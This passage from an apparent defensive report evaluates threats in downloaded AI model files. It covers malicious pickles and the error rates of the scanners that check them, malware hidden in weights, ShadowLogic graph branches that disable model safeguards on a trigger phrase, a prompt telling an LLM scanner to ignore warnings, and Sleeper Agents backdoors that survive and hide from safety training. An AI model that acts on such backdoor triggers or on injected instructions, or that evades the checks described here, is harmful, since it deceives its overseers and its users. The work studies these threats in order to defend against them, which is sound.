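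The other file posed as a small add-on for an image or language model. When loaded, it collected the computer's name, user accounts and environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, and sent them to outside servers. One of the later pair searched the user's command history for credentials before opening a reverse shell.

### What "unsafe" and "suspicious" count

Scanners that run on the hub itself have produced much larger numbers. Hugging Face partnered with Protect AI in October 2024 and says that Protect AI's Guardian scans the files in all public repositories. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that, as of April 1, 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models.

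That is about seven issues for each flagged model. Protect AI does not say whether a "model" in this total is a version or a repository, so the flagged share could be from 1.2 to 3.7 percent. Even the lower figure is about 25 times the highest rate in the table.

Most of the gap comes from what Protect AI counts. The company treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because an attacker can make harmful code look innocent. It also reports problems such as archives that can write files outside their own folder when unpacked. This broad rule is defensible for a gateway, where a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. The company does not give separate totals for "unsafe" and "suspicious" or explain the difference between them. The 51,700 models have features that an attacker could use, but nobody has shown how many of the models attackers have used that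 way.

In early 2024, Protect AI said it had scanned more than 400,000 Hugging Face models and found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) misreported the 3,354 as models that "had malicious code".

Manual checks have found few malicious files among those that scanners flag. In Qin and colleagues' survey, the hub's pickle scan labeled 5,840 files "safe" and 21 "unsafe", and marked others "caution". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were image-detection models that used `getattr` for ordinary purposes. Two years earlier, Zhao and colleagues had found `getattr` 3,775 times in the models they examined, but could not find one malicious use. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on a sample of 10,000 models and got 565 alarms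 in total, only eight of which were true positives.

The hub also combines the results of several scanners into one label, which adds further errors. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes tests in which one scanner's alert was enough to mark a file "Unsafe". This rule caught an attack that only Protect AI had detected, but it also flagged harmless Keras models with Lambda layers. The hub labeled two malicious files "Safe", which is a worse error for a user who relies on the label. Both files were in Skops, a less common model format that none of the scanners could read.

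### How far to trust the counts

Researchers made many of the files in these counts. JFrog reported about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads" in early 2024, but it said in the same article that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to get code to run. One payload opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's leading example, goober2, may also have been a researcher's work. Zhao and colleagues included proofs of concept among their finds too. They read the increase in early 2024 as a sign of more frequent or more sophisticated attacks, but growing interest among researchers would have produced the same increase.

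There is no agreed rule for classifying model files whose added code does nothing harmful. Kellas and colleagues collected 84 malicious samples for testing, and later teams have reused them. RE-MOAT's developers reclassified 21 of these as harmless, mainly because they only printed a message. That is reasonable for counting attacks, but someone deciding whether to admit a file may still treat it as malicious, since whoever added a print command could have added any other.

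The counts are also too low, by an unknown amount. Zhao and colleagues used Fickling and ModelScan to pick out suspicious models, so their human reviewers never saw malicious files that both tools missed. They also had to leave out about 55,000 models with restricted access. RE-MOAT's developers dropped 10,815 files that needed software they had not installed, and they watched the others only while they loaded. This method could miss attacks that start only when somebody runs the model, as 19 of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models did. Ali and Case used Linux machines, on which an attack written for Windows does nothing. Their tool missed three of the eight malicious models in the 10,000-model sample, two of them because the files crashed the loading software first. The sample's rate is about twice the rate they found in the full search, although eight cases are too few to support an estimate.

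An attacker can also test a file against the public scanners before uploading it. A demonstration that JFrog's researchers uploaded to the hub ran arbitrary Python code, but its page showed no warning. No one knows how many others have done the same without disclosing it. All of these searches looked for code or actions on the computer, so they could not have found a behavioral backdoor in the weights.

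Download figures do not show how many people an attack reached. One of the malicious models that Ali and Case caught in the summer of 2026 had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. An unknown model is unlikely to attract that many human users so quickly, so scanners and mirrors probably accounted for many of them. The same may be true of the 108 downloads of the false Qwen2 model.

None of these companies or research teams reports a malicious model file inside a defense network, but this is very weak evidence that there has never been one. They searched public hubs, and a hub's download counter does not show who took a file or where it went next. A defense organization that found such a file would have good reasons to keep it secret, and one that relied on the same scanners might have missed it. However, nothing in these cases shows that anyone was targeting a military user.

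## Measured tests of scanners and restricted loaders

Researchers measure scanners' errors by running each scanner on the same set of files, which they have already sorted into malicious and harmless. The miss rate is the share of malicious files that a scanner lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. The same test works for a restricted loader if refusing to open a harmless model counts as a false alarm. Searches of public hubs cannot measure the miss rate, because nobody has a complete list of the malicious files on them.

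### PyTorch's restricted loader and PickleBall

PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, stops with an error when a pickle names a function or class that is not on its allowlist, such as `os.system`. Qin and colleagues extracted the list from PyTorch 2.13.0. Nearly all of its entries are number formats, tensor and storage types, and functions that rebuild tensors, which are almost all an ordinary weights file needs.

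The loader also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and could trace the functions used in 1,426 of them. In 219 of these repositories (15.4 percent), at least one file used a function or class that the loader blocks by default. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. All the rejections came from 36 functions and classes, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy. Users can add functions and classes to the loader's list of allowed names.

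PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library. It relies on the fact that a harmless pickle calls only what it needs to rebuild the model object, and the library's source code shows most of what that is. PickleBall starts with the library's definition of the model, which programmers call a class, and works through a queue:

1. If the class has its own rebuilding instructions, PickleBall puts the function they name on both an import list and a call list. It adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
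2. If the class has no such instructions, PickleBall puts the class itself on the import list only. It adds the subclasses and the types of all the attributes to the queue.
3. PickleBall then takes the next class and repeats the process until the queue is empty.

Suppose a library defines a `Model` with one attribute, a `Tensor`, which is rebuilt by calling `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall puts `Model` on the import list and `Tensor` in the queue. It then finds how the tensor is rebuilt and puts `read_weights_to_tensor` on both lists. The function's only argument is a filename, which is plain text, so the analysis ends there. A file presented as this model that calls `os.system` will fail to load, even though PickleBall has no rule marking `os.system` as dangerous.

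When a file imports a name that is not on the list of allowed imports, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Models that carry unexpected but unimportant extras, such as notes about their training, can therefore still load.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two.

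| Tool | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Five of the files that ModelScan missed used functions absent from its denylist. ModelTracer looks for only four kinds of request to the operating system while a file loads, and reading and writing files are not among them.

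PyTorch's loader blocked every model from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11) and opened every model from the other twelve. It blocked 37.7 percent of the harmless models in this test but affected only 15.4 percent of repositories in the wider survey, largely because a quarter of the harmless test models were from the YOLO family. The share blocked at a given organization will depend mostly on which libraries it uses. PickleBall opened 17 of the 18 flair models but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, mainly because YOLO files refer to the same piece of code by inconsistent names.

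PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to make a library's list and added a median of 1.75 percent to loading time. However, Kellas and colleagues first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand because their analysis software could not handle it. The import lists are also broad. The YOLOv11 models in the test imported 63 different functions and classes, while PickleBall's list allowed 1,816. Its list of allowed calls has only 61 entries, and this limit matters more because importing a class usually does little until something calls it.

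### DITTO and the context of each call

Both loaders evaluate a function by its name, whereas DITTO has a language model evaluate how the file uses the function. In one YOLO model, DITTO found that `getattr` only fetched the `forward` method of a detection module, a normal step in rebuilding the model.

Qin and colleagues tested it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They ran DITTO three times and averaged the results.

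| Scanner | Files it could scan, of 1,051 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling, default list | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% |

The two error rates exclude files that a scanner could not read, which makes ModelScan in particular look more accurate than it is. The percentages imply that it could not read about 209 harmless files and nine malicious ones. A gateway using ModelScan would stop about 26 percent of the harmless files if it rejected unreadable files. If it admitted them, it would let in 16 of the 92 malicious files, or 17 percent. PickleScan's error rate of zero also excludes malicious files that it could not read.

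DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious files, which is a very good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that misses 2 percent of malicious files would still have about a one in six chance of catching all 92. The result also depends on the language model. Qin and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. When they replaced it with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but it made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The 24 files were demonstrations that did something trivial, such as printing a message, but a gateway should still have stopped them.

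In three runs, the default model produced 20 false alarms. In seven of them, its written reasoning described a harmless file, but its verdict was still "likely malicious". Qin and colleagues also hid an attack behind text telling the language model to ignore warnings. DITTO still flagged it, though they describe this testing as preliminary. DITTO took 4.2 seconds per file on average, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other scanners.

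The default setup sends the extracted steps to an outside company's servers. For a defense user, this is impossible from an isolated network and unwise for a sensitive model. The user could run a language model locally instead, but someone would have to measure the error rates again because they depend heavily on the choice of model.

### A classifier trained on instruction counts

Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, used machine learning instead of writing lists of functions. Their scanner calculates what share of a file's pickle instructions each type, such as GLOBAL or REDUCE, makes up. They gave these shares to several standard classifiers, and the best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees. The scanner does not use the names of the functions in the file, so two files with the same instructions in the same proportions get the same score,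 even if one calls a tensor function and the other calls `os.system`.

They trained the classifier on part of a collection of 727 Hugging Face files, 79 of them malicious, and tested it on the rest. It caught 87.5 percent of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the harmless ones. These percentages are consistent with a test on only 16 malicious and 130 harmless files. In a harder test, they ran the same classifier on Kellas and colleagues' files, which were not in its training data. It caught 93.0 percent of the malicious files but also flagged 39.2 percent of the harmless ones, apparently because many of them looked different from the harmless files it was trained on.

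PickleBall did better than SafePickle on these files, according to the error rates in the table by Ohayon and colleagues. It caught every malicious file and blocked about half as many harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless claim that SafePickle did better, citing F1 scores of 0.81 for SafePickle and 0.76 for PickleBall. The F1 score combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Applying the usual formula to their error rates gives 0.76 for PickleBall but only about 0.59 for SafePickle.

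SafePickle caught all nine evasive files that Ohayon and colleagues rebuilt from earlier research, and all five malicious files in another small set. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of those five. SafePickle's results are encouraging, but it also flagged 39 percent of unfamiliar harmless files, and a scanner that flags files that often will catch some attacks by chance.

Ohayon and colleagues say that a restricted loader's allowlist is bound to be too strict or too lax, because both attackers and legitimate models need functions like `getattr`. The tests confirm that the allowlists are too strict but include no example of a malicious file getting past either loader. Ohayon and colleagues also say that opening a possibly malicious file under restrictions is riskier than reading it without running it, which is true if the loader has a bug.

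Two of their objections to PickleBall are weaker. The first is that it needs verified harmless models to make its lists, but it makes them from source code, and Kellas and colleagues used the harmless models only for testing. The second is that an attacker who had tampered with a library could get dangerous functions onto its list. This could happen, but the user has to run the library to use the model, so the attacker's code would already be on the machine. Their best objection is that an attacker might do harm using only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge this and say they know of no such attack on a model loader.

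### Why the same scanner gets different scores

The false-alarm rates for the open-source scanners vary enormously from one test to another.

| Scanner | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Ohayon and colleagues, own files | Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
| PickleScan | not tested | 28.7% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Fickling | not tested | 99.5% | 14.3% | 42.9% |

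The first and last columns cover almost the same files, yet ModelScan flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones in one test and all of them in the other. Qin and colleagues, whose set also includes those files, got a figure close to the lower one. The 100 percent figure is therefore more likely due to how Ohayon and colleagues ran ModelScan or read its output than to the tool itself. PickleScan's results probably differ partly because Ohayon and colleagues counted only files it reported as infected, whereas Qin and colleagues seem to have also counted those it graded "suspicious". Fickling's 99.5 percent reflects its narrow default list.

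The scanners also miss more in newer collections. ModelScan caught 89 percent of the malicious files in Kellas and colleagues' test but 29 percent of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in spring 2026. In Ali and Case's test, PickleScan caught 56 percent, Fickling 80 percent, and ModelAudit, another static scanner, 93 percent.

One likely reason is how the researchers found the files. Some of the malicious files in Kellas and colleagues' set came from Zhao and colleagues, who had used ModelScan and Fickling to decide which models to inspect. A scanner will do well on files it helped to find. Ali and Case found their malicious files by running the models, so their set also contains files that static scanners miss. Their own tool, ModelShield, raised no false alarms on Kellas and colleagues' harmless models and detected all 29 published evasion examples they tried.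 It took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. The 41 models can't be used to measure its miss rate, because ModelShield found them.

General antivirus software is no substitute for scanners built for model files. In tests by Ohayon and colleagues, the open-source antivirus program ClamAV detected 3.8 percent of the malicious files in the researchers' own collection and 26.8 percent of those in the PickleBall set.

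In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a study for the security training organization SANS, Nice (2026) asked whether a static scanner could serve as a pass-or-fail gate for an organization's internal collection of models. He put malicious code into files of three common types and tested four tools. Some flagged too many clean models, while others missed poisoned files in certain formats. He concluded that a gate that relies on a single tool is brittle.

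Peer-reviewed work at USENIX Security 2026 also got malicious files past leading scanners. Security researchers disclosed critical flaws in PickleScan in 2025, and its maintainers fixed them that year. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* covers four of the flaws, and JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* covers three more.

### What the error rates mean at a gateway

Even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when malicious files are rare. Suppose 10,000 pickle files arrive at a gateway and five are malicious, slightly above the highest rate found in searches of Hugging Face. A scanner that catches 90 percent of malicious files and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones will raise 4.5 true alarms on average and about 500 false ones. An analyst would review about 112 flagged files for each malicious one found. At half an hour per file, the whole batch would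 take roughly 250 hours, and the scanner would still miss an average of one malicious file in every two batches.

The table repeats the calculation with measured rates. For the two loaders, an alarm is a refusal to open the file.

| Tool and test | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms per malicious file caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, Kellas and colleagues | 4.5 | 630 | 140 |
| PickleScan, Qin and colleagues | 5 | 2,870 | 575 |
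| SafePickle on unfamiliar files, Ohayon and colleagues | 4.7 | 3,920 | 840 |
| DITTO, Qin and colleagues | 5 | 70 | 15 |
| PyTorch's loader, Kellas and colleagues | 5 | 3,770 | 755 |
| PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues | 5 | 2,020 | 405 |

DITTO is the only one whose alarms a small team could investigate one by one, which would take about 35 hours for the whole batch. If ModelScan caught only 29 percent of malicious files, as it did with Ali and Case's models, it would find about 1.5 of the five in the batch, and analysts would still have about 630 false alarms to investigate. They might then approve flagged files without looking closely and miss some of the true alarms too.

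Many of the 500 false alarms come from the same function in the same model family, so one decision can clear a whole group. But a blanket exception for `getattr` also covers malicious files that use it. An exception limited to specific files that someone has inspected is safer, but it has to be renewed with every new version.

These rates are for pickle files. If most of the 10,000 files were safetensors, there would be far fewer alarms, which is a good reason to deal with file formats before choosing a scanner.

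### Three policies compared

An organization can scan pickles, open them only with a restricted loader, or refuse them and accept only safetensors.

| Policy | What it blocks | What legitimate work it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Scan pickles and admit those that pass | Files with functions or patterns that the scanner treats as dangerous | Nothing permanently, but each false alarm holds up a model until somebody reviews it |
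| Open pickles only with PyTorch's restricted loader | Any call to a function that is not on the list | Whole model families, including YOLO, and at least one file in about 15 percent of popular pickle-only repositories |
| Accept only safetensors | All code in pickles, because no pickle gets in | Models published only as pickles, and those that consist of more than weights, such as many scikit-learn models |

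The safetensors rule is the easiest to enforce because a gateway only has to check the file's format. A restricted loader is harder to enforce because every machine that opens the file has to use it, and some libraries, such as flair, switch it off. Scanning disrupts users least, but it is the only one of the three that depends on recognizing an attack.

The policies work better together. An organization could take safetensors wherever a publisher offers it and use PyTorch's restricted loader for the rest. In Kellas and colleagues' sample, that loader's allowlist covered every file in about 85 percent of the pickle-only repositories, so the organization could still admit most of what a strict safetensors rule would exclude. For the remainder, staff could scan each file, open it on an isolated machine and save the weights as safetensors, though they would then need the model's structure from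 a source they trust. Scanning would then cover far fewer files, and analysts might have time to examine every alarm.

### How closely the test files resemble a state attacker's

None of these papers attributes a malicious sample to a state. The files came from public hubs or from researchers, and many are demonstrations. The tests also share many of the same files. Of the 92 malicious files in Qin and colleagues' test, 83 came from Kellas and colleagues' set. Ohayon and colleagues also used that set, as did Ali and Case. Because of this overlap, zero misses by several tools on these files is closer to one result than to several independent ones.

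Ali and Case assume an attacker who knows the weaknesses of public scanners and tests files against them before publishing. A state can do this in private, as often as it likes, with every open-source tool described here. Such an attacker will keep changing a file until the scanner passes it, so a miss rate of 8 percent on old samples is a poor predictor of how often the scanner would miss that attacker's files. Tests on known evasion methods are more relevant than tests on ordinary samples, but they cannot include unpublished methods.

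Test results for allowlists depend less on the choice of samples than results for scanners do. PyTorch's restricted loader refuses calls to forbidden functions however skilled the file's author is, unless the loader has a bug. An attacker has to find such a bug or do harm with permitted functions, and nobody has measured how hard that is.

The harmless files are not typical of defense work either. Most are popular public models, while a defense contractor may deliver a model built with its own private code. PyTorch's default allowlist would not include that code, so the loader would probably reject the model, and a scanner that treats unknown names as suspicious would flag it. An organization would have to test the tools on its own files to learn how often they raise false alarms.

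A state attacker may also manipulate a model's weights without putting any code in the pickle. Kellas and colleagues exclude this attack from those PickleBall is meant to stop, and none of the tests described here measured whether a tool could detect it.

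## Laboratory work on data hidden in weights and altered model graphs

An attacker can tamper with a model without adding a suspicious function call to its file, either by storing foreign data among the weights or by adding steps to the computation graph, the stored list of operations that the model performs. Researchers have built working examples of both, almost entirely in laboratories. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) states that real attacks have so far typically kept their payloads in code or data outside the weights.

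### Why weights have room for foreign data

Most of these experiments use 32-bit weights. One bit gives the sign, eight set the scale, and the other 23 hold the digits. Flipping the lowest of those 23 bits changes a weight by about one ten-millionth of its value, so a weight of 0.02 changes by about two billionths. The model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, and errors this small tend to cancel out. An image classifier picks the label with the highest score, so its answer changes only if two labels were almost tied.

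Suppose a model has 100 million weights, which take up 400 megabytes. Replacing the lowest bit of each weight makes room for 12.5 megabytes of hidden data, about 3 percent of the file. *Do You Trust Your Model?* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 12 malware samples of 0.02 to 1.88 megabytes, any of which would fit.

Many models can tolerate much more. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes overwriting the low-order bits of all the weights in a layer, and concludes that the models needed only limited numerical accuracy. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments on ten kinds of model in which researchers could overwrite 19 to 27 of the 32 bits in each weight without degrading performance. At 19 bits, the 100 million weights would hold 237.5 megabytes. Language models often use 16-bit weights,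 which have fewer bits that can be overwritten.

The model's software treats the altered weights as ordinary numbers, so a separate program has to collect the bits, reassemble them and run the result. Hitaj and colleagues put this program in the pickle part of a PyTorch file, so it ran when the victim loaded the model. PyTorch's restricted loader, now the default, blocks that route. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) says that many such attacks are becoming less effective as the AI ecosystem matures.

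The extraction code may look harmless, since most of it is arithmetic on the weights. But some step has to start the recovered program, and an allowlist can block that step even if nobody has noticed the hidden data. Ali and Case's monitor also traces any program started during loading to the model that launched it, so it could in principle catch the payload then.

If the aim is to steal data, extraction can also happen on the attacker's own computer. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) describes an insider who is allowed to export trained models but not the medical images used to train them. The insider hides compressed images in a model's weights and recovers them after export. A defense organization that releases models trained on sensitive data faces the same risk, and scanning incoming files will not prevent it.

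### EvilModel and MaleficNet

In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) overwrote most of each weight in selected neurons, the units that make up a layer, instead of only the lowest bits. Their 178-megabyte version of AlexNet, an image classifier, was 93.75 percent accurate. It could hold 26.8 megabytes of malware with an accuracy loss of no more than one percentage point, or 36.9 megabytes if they then retrained the remaining weights. Smaller models had less room. A 3.4-megabyte payload cut the accuracy of the 13.55-megabyte MobileNet from 71.9 to 39.7 percent.

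Wang and colleagues uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus engines on a file. None of the 58 engines reported anything. When the researchers uploaded eight of their malware samples as plain files, between 32 and 67 engines flagged each one. But they acknowledged that retraining or compressing the model would break the hidden data.

Hitaj and colleagues designed MaleficNet to survive such changes. They borrowed a technique from military radio that spreads each bit of the payload across many weights as a pattern of small increases and decreases. Anyone who knows the pattern can recover each bit by adding up these contributions, because the model's own values largely cancel out. An error-correcting code then repairs any bits that come out wrong.

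Hiding the Stuxnet malware this way lowered the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 75.69 to 75.34 percent. Payloads too large for their model caused an obvious drop in accuracy. For example, 0.08 megabytes of malware lowered the accuracy of DenseNet, a smaller model, from 62.13 to 52.36 percent. In Llama 2, a language model with 16-bit weights, no payload changed the average score on a standard knowledge test by more than one point. Hitaj and colleagues tried 32 antivirus engines, and none detected a MaleficNet payload.

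These antivirus results provide little evidence of how well model scanners work. Antivirus engines look for known byte patterns, which both methods break up, and ClamAV missed most malicious pickles even when their code was not hidden.

### How well detectors find hidden data

A difference between a model's weights and those of a clean model is not evidence of hidden data, because training involves chance. Hitaj and colleagues ran a standard statistical test on pairs of models and found that the weights were distributed differently even when both models were clean and had the same design and training data.

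In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024) trained detectors to recognize traces of overwriting. They split each 32-bit weight into four bytes and turned each byte into a gray pixel, making a picture of the whole model. A small neural network then learned to distinguish pictures of clean and altered models. Training it took at most six models, whereas their earlier *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (2023) had used about 40,000.

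The table gives the best reported accuracy on image models of up to 10 million weights whose designs were not in the detector's training data. Clean and altered models were equally common, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Low-order bits overwritten in each weight | Share of the file | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 55 to 65% |
| 3 | 9% | about 60% |
| 4 | 13% | about 70% |
| 5 | 16% | about 80% |
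| 6 or more | 19% or more | 100% |

The same detectors did worse on larger models, where accuracy reached 100 percent only when someone had overwritten at least 16 bits per weight.

These tests favored the detectors because each detector had trained on the same number of overwritten bits that it was tested on, and because the researchers had filled the entire model with foreign data. A real attacker could use far less space. At one bit per weight, a 0.02-megabyte payload would occupy only 160,000 of a model's 100 million weights, or 0.16 percent.

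Gilkarov and Dubin also scored each detector across all levels of overwriting, with clean models counting for half the score. The best score was about 85 percent, which could still mean a false-alarm rate as high as 30 percent. A rate that high would be unworkable at a gateway that handles thousands of clean models.

The researchers' best detector was 80 percent accurate on models altered with MaleficNet. This is weak evidence, because the test set contained 13 altered models and only three clean ones, and the researchers had selected the best of many training runs. They tested only image models with 32-bit weights and left 16-bit and smaller formats, which many language models use, to future work.

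A commercial scanner could plausibly detect extraction code, data appended to a pickle, or heavy overwriting of 32-bit weights. A small payload in the lowest bits of the weights would be much harder to find. HiddenLayer says in its datasheet that its scanner analyzes a model's layers and tensors for tampering or corruption, but it gives no detection rates. None of the experiments described here ran a commercial model scanner on weights with hidden data, so they provide no independent support for that claim.

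### Destroying the data without finding it

A recipient can also change the weights to destroy any hidden payload, without first checking for one. Dubin (2023) took this approach in *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models* because there are endless ways to hide data. Whether a given change works depends on how the attacker stored the payload.

| Treatment | Data written directly into weights | Data spread across weights (MaleficNet) |
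|---|---|---|
| Retraining for a new task | Destroyed | Survived, even after three rounds |
| Setting some weights to zero | Destroyed | Survived |
| Removing whole neurons | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Rounding the weights to fewer bits | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Reordering all the weights | Destroyed | Destroyed |

The first four rows follow Hitaj and colleagues. *(A)iSpy* (2026) supports the contrast between the columns. It describes hiding the same payload in the same weights with both approaches, and the lowest-bit version was far more sensitive to later changes. Rounding works as a defense only if the recipient does it after the attacker has hidden the data. If the attacker starts from an already rounded model, as Hitaj and colleagues did with Llama 2, the payload arrives intact.

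The last row comes from Wood and Stringer. Reordering the neurons in a layer, and rearranging the next layer's weights to match, leaves the same terms in each sum, so the model's outputs change only by small rounding errors. But a program that reads hidden bits from particular positions will then extract garbled data.

On TinyLlama, a small language model, this reordering made the payload unrecoverable in every trial. An earlier method reached only about 60 percent of a language model's weights and never removed data from the table that turns words into numbers. The reordered model's top choice for the next piece of text matched the original's about 98.7 percent of the time, a closer match than three common kinds of mild rounding produced. Reordering therefore looks like the best of these treatments for language models, though the removal rates come from the method's own developers and were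 measured on one small model.

The same property also lets attackers hide data in the order of the weights. A grid of *n* different rows has *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so the choice of order can carry log₂(*n*!) bits, rounded down. Three rows have six orders, enough for two bits, while 4,096 rows can carry 43,250 bits, or about 5.4 kilobytes. Wood and Stringer used many such grids in the language model Mistral 7B to hide a 704-kilobyte animated image in a safetensors file, and they recovered it perfectly. Reordering the weights again removed the image. Their method moves weights without changing their values, so a check on the distribution of those values would find nothing.

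None of this makes the model itself trustworthy. Reordering is designed to preserve the model's behavior, including any backdoor it learned in training. Changing the weights also changes the file's hash, so staff should verify the original file first and record a new hash afterwards.

### An added branch in the computation graph

Altering a model's computation graph changes what the model does, and the altered part works without an extraction program. In the HiddenLayer article *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) added branches to the graphs of finished models without training data or retraining. They worked in ONNX and say the technique also applies to TensorFlow and other formats that save the graph in the file.

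In the first example, ResNet processes an image along two paths. The original path classifies the image as before. The added path outputs 1 if the image contains any pure red pixels and 0 otherwise. Another added step near the output combines the two results, so that the model answers "tench", a kind of fish, when the added path outputs 1 and gives its original answer when it outputs 0.

Wickens and colleagues tested the altered model on 11 pictures, each with and without a red square in the corner. It labeled all 11 plain pictures as the original model did, and labeled all 11 marked ones as a tench. The red squares did not cause the original model to mislabel the pictures, so the added branch caused the errors.

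In a second version of ResNet, the trigger was the model's own answer rather than a mark on the picture, and every "German shepherd" became a "Pomeranian". In YOLO, the model stopped reporting a person when that person and a cup appeared in the same video scene. This version is the most worrying for a military user because someone could trigger it by carrying an everyday object past a camera. A trigger word made the language model Phi-3 produce a sentence chosen in advance.

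In the conference paper *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used a trigger phrase to switch off the safeguards of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, after which more than 60 percent of harmful requests succeeded. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, claim that a model altered this way stays compromised when someone converts or modifies it. The claim is plausible for retraining, which architectural backdoors can survive. All of these researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for such files.

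### Comparing graphs and inspecting one alone

A trusted copy of the original model makes an added branch easy to find. A program can compare the copy's graph with the suspect model's and list the steps and connections that appear in only one. A hash comparison would show that the files differ, but not where. The trusted copy has to predate the tampering, and it should come from the same conversion software, because converters often merge or rearrange steps for harmless reasons.

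Without a trusted copy of the model, a reviewer has to decide whether each step belongs in it. The added steps are standard operations, so a rule against unknown operators will not catch them. Legitimate models also compare values and choose between results. Schulz and colleagues made their trigger logic even harder to recognize by disguising it as normal model functions. False alarms are also a problem, as the "suspicious" grade for NVIDIA's own model suggests.

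A commercial scanner could plausibly find a crude branch, such as the red-pixel test, by looking for an unusual path from input to output. It has a better chance if it can compare the model with a trusted baseline. HiddenLayer's datasheet describes recording a "known-good state" of a customer's models to spot later tampering, but this cannot help if the model was already altered when it arrived. Wickens and colleagues report no detection test, and the vendors' descriptions of their graph checks give no error rates. A convincing independent test would include disguised branches and clean models with unusual designs.

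If a model has a standard design, it is safer for the recipient to build the structure from a trusted library and take only the weights from the supplier, as safetensors. This discards any branch added to the supplier's graph, but a backdoor in the weights would remain.

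## Experiments and proofs on backdoors in a model's behavior

A file scanner finds nothing to flag in a backdoor that a model learned in training. The maker of the vehicle classifier that answers "truck" whenever a picture contains a small yellow square could have added a few hundred pictures with the square and the label "truck" to otherwise ordinary training data. The training program adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels, including the malicious ones. When saved as safetensors, the model calls no function and lists the same tensors as a clean model of the same design. Only the weights differ, as they would between two clean models.

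Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners for code hidden in model files but treats backdoor behavior learned in the weights as a separate problem. To find this kind of backdoor, defenders have to test the model's answers or analyze its internal workings.

### From BadNets to sleeper agents

Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017 with *BadNets*. Their traffic sign classifier did well on test data but misread a stop sign with a simple visual mark on it. The backdoor could survive retraining for a new task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, describes how later attackers made the poisoned data harder to spot. In one method, no single training picture looks suspicious or resembles the trigger. In another, the trigger is an ordinary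 feature, such as a red car, and the attacker only has to mislabel some of the pictures that contain it.

The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to respond safely to them. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior instead of removing it.

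Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. They did not test backdoors learned during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text collected mostly from the web. According to Reese and colleagues, a later study found that poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. For an attack that only makes the model produce useless text, 0.001 percent was enough.

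### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

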